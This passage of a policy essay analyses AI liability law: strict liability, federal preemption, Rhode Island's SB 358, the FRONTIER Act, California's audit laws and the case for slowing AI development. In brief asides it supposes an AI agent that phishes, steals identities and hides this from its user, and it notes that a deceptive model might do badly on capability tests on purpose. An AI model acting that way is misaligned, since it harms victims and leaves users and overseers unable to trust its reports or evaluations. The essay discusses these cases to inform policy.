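- They could apply true strict liability when an AI system physically injures someone.

Dickinson doesn't choose between these, but he calls strict liability a viable path. His main disagreement with Weil is therefore about who should change the law.

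Weil wants a statute because some victims might otherwise recover nothing. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Presuming carelessness wouldn't help much, because that presumption is for injuries that normally happen only through carelessness, and an injury that no known precaution can prevent isn't one of them.

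SB 358, the Rhode Island bill that Weil worked on, would make the developer pay in a case like this. Some torts require intent, so the bill lets courts infer an AI system's state of mind from its behaviour, as they would for a person, unless the developer rebuts the inference. A judge could adopt a similar rule without a statute, but courts took five or six years to reach binding rulings in the car cases, and each ruling covered only one state.

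Dickinson also suggests that people buy insurance against injuries that are nobody's fault. The insurance would compensate injured people but give the developer no reason to prevent the next injury.

Dickinson's argument for waiting is stronger against the FRONTIER Act than against SB 358. He thinks broad standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, cope better with changing technology than precise rules, such as a speed limit, and the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is a precise rule. SB 358 asks whether the system's conduct would be a tort if a person had done the same thing, so it takes most of its content from the general law that Dickinson wants to preserve.

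### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and later advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks lawsuits could badly damage the AI industry. He points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media all had some protection from liability. Ball would let AI companies and their business customers agree by contract who pays for foreseeable harm. AI systems representing each side could negotiate the terms for each use, so a hospital might bear more of the risk than a florist. AI companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

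One reader objected that many victims will never have signed a contract with an AI company. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms. Weil and Arnold would also let developers and customers divide losses by contract, but they would keep tort law for everyone else.

As a compromise, Ball proposes protecting companies from negligence claims if they follow agreed safety practices. This would bring back Collingridge's dilemma, because somebody would have to decide now which practices are good enough. Weil and Arnold also call such protection risky because a company that met the agreed standard would have little reason to do more.

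Ball opposes waiting because he thinks doing nothing is the riskiest option for AI developers, since judges could impose strict liability on them without any legislature voting for it. He accepts that his contracts wouldn't suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. He suggests handling those with collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or with narrow technical standards.

### What liability has cost other industries

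Vaccines are the best evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market. Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine lawsuits against American makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three manufacturers left the market, and production problems at the third caused shortages in 1984. The remaining manufacturer estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault, and it limited lawsuits against manufacturers.

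Small aircraft are a less certain example. American production fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, one of the largest manufacturers, stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed liability, though fuel prices, recession and a glut of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna started making them again.

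Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm they cause. This argument is convincing for a company that earns a large part of the value its product creates. But vaccine makers could be sued for every injury and earned only a small part of the benefit of preventing disease, so leaving the market could make sense for them even though the vaccine did far more good than harm. Companies that release free AI tools or publish their models' weights are in a similar position.

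There is little evidence on what AI liability would cost. Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

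Congress fixed the vaccine problem about two years after the shortages, and it helped small-aircraft manufacturers eight years after Cessna decided to stop making piston aircraft. Both times it limited liability. Legislatures do that far more readily than they expand liability, so a premature liability law is probably easier to correct than a late one.

Liability could also help big companies keep out smaller rivals. This risk comes mostly from compulsory insurance, since a rich company could set aside its own money while a start-up would have to find an insurer. But start-ups that build on other companies' models could benefit from a law like SB 358, because the original developer would pay for harm that the start-up did not intend and could not have foreseen. The FRONTIER Act avoids burdening small firms by applying its heavier duties only to developers with over $50 million in revenue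 and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Exempting small companies from liability would be riskier than exempting them from audits, because a small company can also do enormous damage.

Competition with China is another common argument for waiting. If American developers have to pay for harm and buy insurance, they may move more slowly than their Chinese rivals. American liability law would also cover harm that Chinese systems cause in the United States, though victims would find it hard to collect. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023, they have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. A slowdown matters less the further ahead the Americans are. MacAskill is much more confident of an American lead in his 2027 scenario than in his 2045 one, so on his view a small delay would matter less if AGI comes soon.

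### Who can act while Congress waits

If Congress does nothing, states can still pass liability laws and judges can still develop the general law. Federal preemption could stop both. Supporters of waiting disagree about preemption. Frazier wants to stop the states, while Dickinson relies on state tort law and trusts courts to adapt it. A federal law that blocked tort claims would prevent courts from doing that.

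A few words can determine whether a federal law blocks tort claims. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a ban on certain state boat safety "laws or regulations" did not block ordinary injury claims. In 2008 it held that a ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices did block negligence and strict liability claims over a heart catheter. The table shows what each recent AI proposal would do.

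| Proposal | Date | Effect on tort claims | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | May 2025 | Blocks liability laws written for AI; probably spares general tort law | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | None directly; pressures states not to pass AI laws | In force |
| White House framework | March 2026 | None unless Congress turns it into law | No law passed |
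| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Unclear; freezes state laws on AI development for three years | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | None directly; companies could cite it in court | No court has endorsed its theory |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Spares general tort law; shields licensed auditors | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Trahan's revision | November 2026 | Also spares state laws stricter than the federal one | Full text unpublished |

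The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI for ten years. It exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, but it explicitly barred civil liability rules specific to AI. SB 358 would therefore have been unenforceable until 2035. Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, so Weil's claim that the moratorium would leave no accountability at all is too strong. But ten years is a long time on short timelines. In the constant-chance model, transformative AI has an 82% chance of arriving within ten years if the median is four years away, and a 25% chance if the median is 24 years away.

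After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the administration tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Even if he is right, a state considering a liability law now has to expect a federal lawsuit and perhaps the loss of broadband money.

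The three-year freeze first appeared in a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It covered state laws related to AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Those arguably include a strict liability law for AI developers, but probably not the general duty of reasonable care. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 legislators from 42 states warned Congress in a letter that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

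The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, grew out of the same framework, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption clause is narrower. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets state safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, and preserves generally applicable laws. Negligence and products liability should count as generally applicable. SB 358 is less secure because it applies only to AI, although it doesn't deal with transparency, audits or incident reporting, the three subjects on which the Act restricts the states. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the clause.

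Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would directly limit one kind of liability. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to assess their safety. If a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but assessors would probably check more carefully if they had to pay for their mistakes.

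Congress could go much further. In August Obernolte co-sponsored the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which would bar common-law claims against carmakers for failing to exceed federal safety standards. A similar clause in an AI law would protect any developer that met the federal minimum, even if it had ignored a cheap precaution that would have prevented the harm.

If a state waits, Congress may take away its power to act. A law passed early may not survive either. Trahan's November revision would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter.

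### Comparing the two mistakes

Early reform can be a mistake because the law proves unnecessary, and waiting can be a mistake because the law comes too late. Let p be the chance that early reform is needed, and let R be how many times worse it is to be late than premature. If being premature costs 1, starting early is better when:

p × R > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 1 / (1 + R)

If being late is ten times as bad as acting early unnecessarily, acting early is better once the chance that the law will be needed exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The threshold rises to 33% if being late is twice as bad, and to 67% if it is only half as bad. In the ten-times case, the earlier rule, which compared p × H with C, would give 10% because it includes the downside of acting early even when the law turns out to be needed.

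The constant-chance model can supply a value for p. Suppose a legislature can start a four-year reform now or in five years. If transformative AI arrives between four and nine years from now, only the early start puts the law in place in time. The table counts every other outcome as premature, including arrival in the first four years, before either law would apply.

| Median arrival | Chance that only the early law is in time | How many times worse lateness must be to justify starting now |
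|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 21% | 3.9 |
| 4 years away | 29% | 2.5 |
| 10 years away | 22% | 3.5 |
| 24 years away | 12% | 7.3 |

If being late is ten times as bad, starting now is right under every median in the table. If it is only twice as bad, waiting five years is right under all of them. Whether people agree about early reform can therefore depend on how bad they think being late is, rather than on whether they share the same timeline.

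The ratio depends heavily on how far liability reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a premature law costs $20 billion a year in lost products and Congress takes five years to repeal it, for a total of $100 billion. Suppose also that a timely law would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $100 billion. Acting too early and acting too late are then equally bad, so early action is justified only if the chance that the law is needed exceeds 50%. If the law lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten points, acting too late would be ten times as bad as acting too early, and the threshold would fall to about 9%.

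The harm of legislating too early, relative to legislating too late, also differs between reforms. Even a small benefit could justify a statute that settles whether AI is a product, whereas supporters of compulsory insurance need better evidence that it would prevent a catastrophe. An expiry date would reduce the harm from a premature law. Delay would also matter less if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, at least for harms that depend on wide use.

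## Ways to make the law faster or AI development slower

Reformers who fear that liability law will come too late can try to speed up the law or slow down AI development. In the constant-chance model, bringing the law forward by two years has the same effect as delaying AI by two years. Legislators can save some of that time by how they write the law.

### Laws that are ready sooner

Weil has said he wants bills ready for when politicians become willing to act. A ready draft shortens the drafting stage, which accounted for most of the difference between the Superfund law and the Oil Pollution Act. It may also shorten the debate after a big enough shock. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of its provisions came from proposals officials had made before the attacks.

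But AI companies could also have a bill ready when Congress is rushing to respond to a disaster. After the same attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability even sooner. A bill drafted in advance may also not cover the disaster that happens. The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking would do nothing for the victims of an engineered pandemic, so broad drafts like Rhode Island's SB 358 are safer.

A legislature can also pass a law now whose duties begin only when a model reaches a set level of capability. Legislators can then debate the law before anyone needs it, and companies pay little if that level turns out to be decades away. The EU's AI Act already works partly like this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training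 took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models using criteria such as test results, autonomy and the number of business users, though the paper finds it mostly unclear what would lead the Commission to do so.

Capability triggers need tests that people trust, and METR's tasks already can't reliably measure the best models. A company that tests its own models has a reason not to test them thoroughly, and a deceptive model might do badly on purpose. A law that applies only once a model is released would also miss models that companies use internally, perhaps for long periods, to speed up their own research.

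*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes using computing power only to decide which models need testing. Outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework would give developers six months from enactment to start working with an independent evaluator. That is far shorter than the preparation time in most of the laws discussed earlier, but the deadline covers inspection rather than compensation for victims.

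Insurance requirements that rise with capability save time at the last stage, when courts interpret the law. In the version Weil proposes, companies would start paying premiums before any court had decided a case. If the statute also included a rule for raising the required amount, legislators wouldn't have to amend it for each generation of models. Fixed amounts go out of date. For example, American companies that truck ordinary freight between states have had to carry $750,000 of liability cover since the 1980s, and inflation has since cut the real value of that amount by more than half.

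Insurers might all refuse to cover a new kind of system. The insurance requirement would then work as a ban, and legislators who hadn't intended one would come under pressure to drop it. The requirement also relies on the same capability tests as a trigger.

Legislators can leave details to an agency, which can then update them without another vote. Congress did this for vaccine injuries. The compensation fund uses a table of injuries presumed to be caused by a vaccine, and the health secretary can revise it. An AI law could similarly let an agency decide which systems are dangerous enough for strict liability.

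Agencies can be slow too. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the result in court. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Weil doubts that agencies understand AI as well as the companies do, and expects them to make some rules too strict and others too lax. A president who dislikes the law can leave the agency's rulemaking power unused. A federal agency also can't give victims a right to sue that Congress didn't create, so the statute has to include that right.

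An expiry date can shorten debate because hesitant legislators risk less by voting for a law that ends automatically. A review clause reassures them less but keeps the law in force while officials update it. SB 813, a Californian bill on AI audits, originally used both ideas. Under the March 2025 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a private certifier's authority would have ended after three years unless the state renewed it, and the attorney general could have revoked it earlier if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete.

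Expiry dates can also weaken deterrence. A developer designing a system in 2030 has little to fear from a liability law that ends in 2031, unless the law still covers later harm from systems released before then. Useful laws can lapse by accident. The federal programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers lapsed for almost two weeks in January 2015. But an expiry date does little to guarantee that a law will end, as Congress has repeatedly extended the Price-Anderson Act.

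The quickest option may be for one large state to act before Congress. Selling a safer model in California and a riskier one in Nevada would be awkward, so precautions that companies take because of Californian law will often protect people elsewhere. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The obvious risk is that Congress will preempt the state law. AP reported on 4 December that members of Congress still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, so a company deciding what to build has to guess whether the state law will survive.

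### Standards that courts can already use

Standards can affect liability without a new statute. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather reports that sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court held in 1932 that these tugs should have had them, because a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues explain the decision by noting that a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

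They conclude from cases like this that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A person suing a developer for negligence could point to a precaution in the framework that the developer had ignored, and the fact that no other developer took it either would not be a complete defense. "Legal force" somewhat overstates this, because a jury can treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires but doesn't have to agree with it.

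Plaintiffs can also use a company's published safety framework against both that company and its competitors. If Anthropic describes a test for deception and runs it on every model, someone suing a competitor can argue that the test was practical and affordable. This doesn't require new legislation, so developers' lawyers can start to worry about the framework as soon as it is published, although a binding ruling may still be years away.

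This gives companies a reason to publish vague frameworks. A company can also defend itself by showing that it did everything a standard recommends. The method is weakest where nobody knows a good precaution, as may be true in Weil's drug trial.

Kierans and colleagues are less worried than van der Merwe and colleagues that fear of lawsuits will stop companies from recording risks. They cite Decker and Rauhut, who talked to judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and found that thorough records of good governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is encouraging, but nuclear operators already face compulsory inspections and have capped liability. An AI company with neither might reasonably decide it is safer to write less down.

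### California's experiment with outside verification

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405. The two laws are a good test of whether a state can quickly set up outside checks on AI, and of how doing so affects liability.

SB 813 originally offered developers a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if private certifiers had approved their systems. In Weil's drug trial, a certificate could have left the participants without compensation, even though the certifier had missed the deception too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The state's Chamber of Commerce and lawyers who represent consumers both opposed the bill.

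Legislators then removed most of it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the complete defence became a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove. Later versions dropped the presumption too. By July 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber's objection that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and its standards. The Senate gave its final approval six days later.

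The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must do to qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show technical expertise and explain how they measure risk. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

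AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't audit a company if a financial interest would be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and banned auditors from taking a job at a company they had audited for a year after the audit.

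SB 813 no longer includes any protection from liability, and the official summary of AB 1405 mentions none. SB 813 instead has a rule of evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury a good audit, but the claimant can still argue that it missed the problem.

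The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, thinks this could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. The group argues in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent the day after the August amendments, that companies will buy audits to protect themselves in court. The group also objects that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how, and it wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final text rules out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but it doesn't mention companies that skip the audit, so a claimant could compare such a company to a tug owner who didn't buy a radio.

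If the alliance is right, SB 813 might make developers more careful without ordering them to do anything. Its effect would probably be small at first, because California has not yet specified what makes a good audit, and the law defines the audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that a company followed all its procedures but reveal little about whether its model deceives people.

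Independent auditing is also expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. An auditor that can't afford such an investigation needs help from the company it is investigating, and California's laws don't provide any money to reduce that dependence.

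The experiment saves disappointingly little time. Legislators proposed AB 1405 in early 2025, so even this modest law will have taken nearly four years to apply in full. In the constant-chance model, transformative AI has about an even chance of arriving before the register's deadline if the median arrival date is two years away, and a 30% chance if it is four years away.

### What two extra years would do

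In September 2026 Amodei called for "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it.

The table shows how much delaying every possible arrival date by the same amount would help a liability reform that takes four years.

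| Median arrival without a slowdown | Chance that reform comes first | With one extra year | With two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 2 years away | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 4 years away | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 10 years away | 76% | 81% | 87% |
| 24 years away | 89% | 92% | 94% |

If the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away, delaying it by two years doubles the chance that liability law is reformed in time. The same delay adds 21 percentage points if the median is four years and only 5 if it is 24 years, so a slowdown matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon.

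A complete two-year halt to AI development can start later without reducing the reform's chance of success, as long as it ends by the time the law applies. On a two-year median, that chance is 50% whether the halt begins today or two years from now. If the halt begins after three years, only one year of it falls before the law applies, and the chance is 35%. Developing AI at half speed for the next four years also gives a 50% chance, but even a one-year delay reduces it to 42%.

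These figures assume that companies don't make up the lost time. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a halt, they could move unusually fast once it ended. The figures also assume that legislators keep working on reform. A halt would remove much of the urgency that has brought AI liability to Congress's attention, and if reform then took six years instead of four, the delay would use up the two years gained by the halt.

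### Whether a slowdown could come sooner than reform

Fewer people have to agree to a voluntary slowdown than to a statute. A handful of companies lead the field, and their chief executives can change a training schedule without a legislature's approval. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, and few liability bills get a committee hearing that quickly.

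The accord, however, deals mostly with voluntary measures such as safety audits, not with slowing development, though AP notes that it left open the possibility of later regulation. Newsday (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but companies can decline. Even if every company took part and the month-long review delayed development as well as release, the chance of timely reform with a two-year median timeline would rise only from 25% to about 26%.

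Scientists have stopped work voluntarily before. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and most of the work resumed after they agreed on safety rules at a conference the following February. But little money was at stake then, and scientists lost very little by waiting seven months.

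AI companies would lose a lot by pausing development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI the same year. Two years later the California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that no pause had happened. The people asking for more time now include the head of a leading company, but he and his competitors still have to worry that a rival will use the time to overtake them.

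An agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break antitrust law. Weil suggests that Congress may need to grant an exemption to ease the race between developers, in which case the agreement would have to wait for legislation. An American agreement wouldn't bind foreign developers, and Trump regards fast development as essential to competing with other countries.

A compulsory pause would stop companies from undercutting each other. A group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for one in the first week of December, with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good legislation. But Congress would probably have to pass the pause first. A pause on all frontier development is more drastic than a liability law, and the companies would have even more reason to fight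 it.

Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, a precedent that gives little reason to expect quick results. Activists launched the movement in 1980 and won a vote in the House of Representatives by 1983, but the resolution was non-binding, the Senate rejected the idea, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. If an AI campaign took three years to win an actual halt, much of the benefit to a liability reform that takes four years would already be gone.

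A voluntary slowdown could begin years before a liability law applied, but it would be hard to sustain for two years because companies would gain by breaking it. A compulsory slowdown would last longer, but there is little reason to think Congress would pass one sooner than a liability law. The best chance of a quick halt is probably another incident, larger than the attack on Hugging Face, that frightens the companies and the president at the same time.
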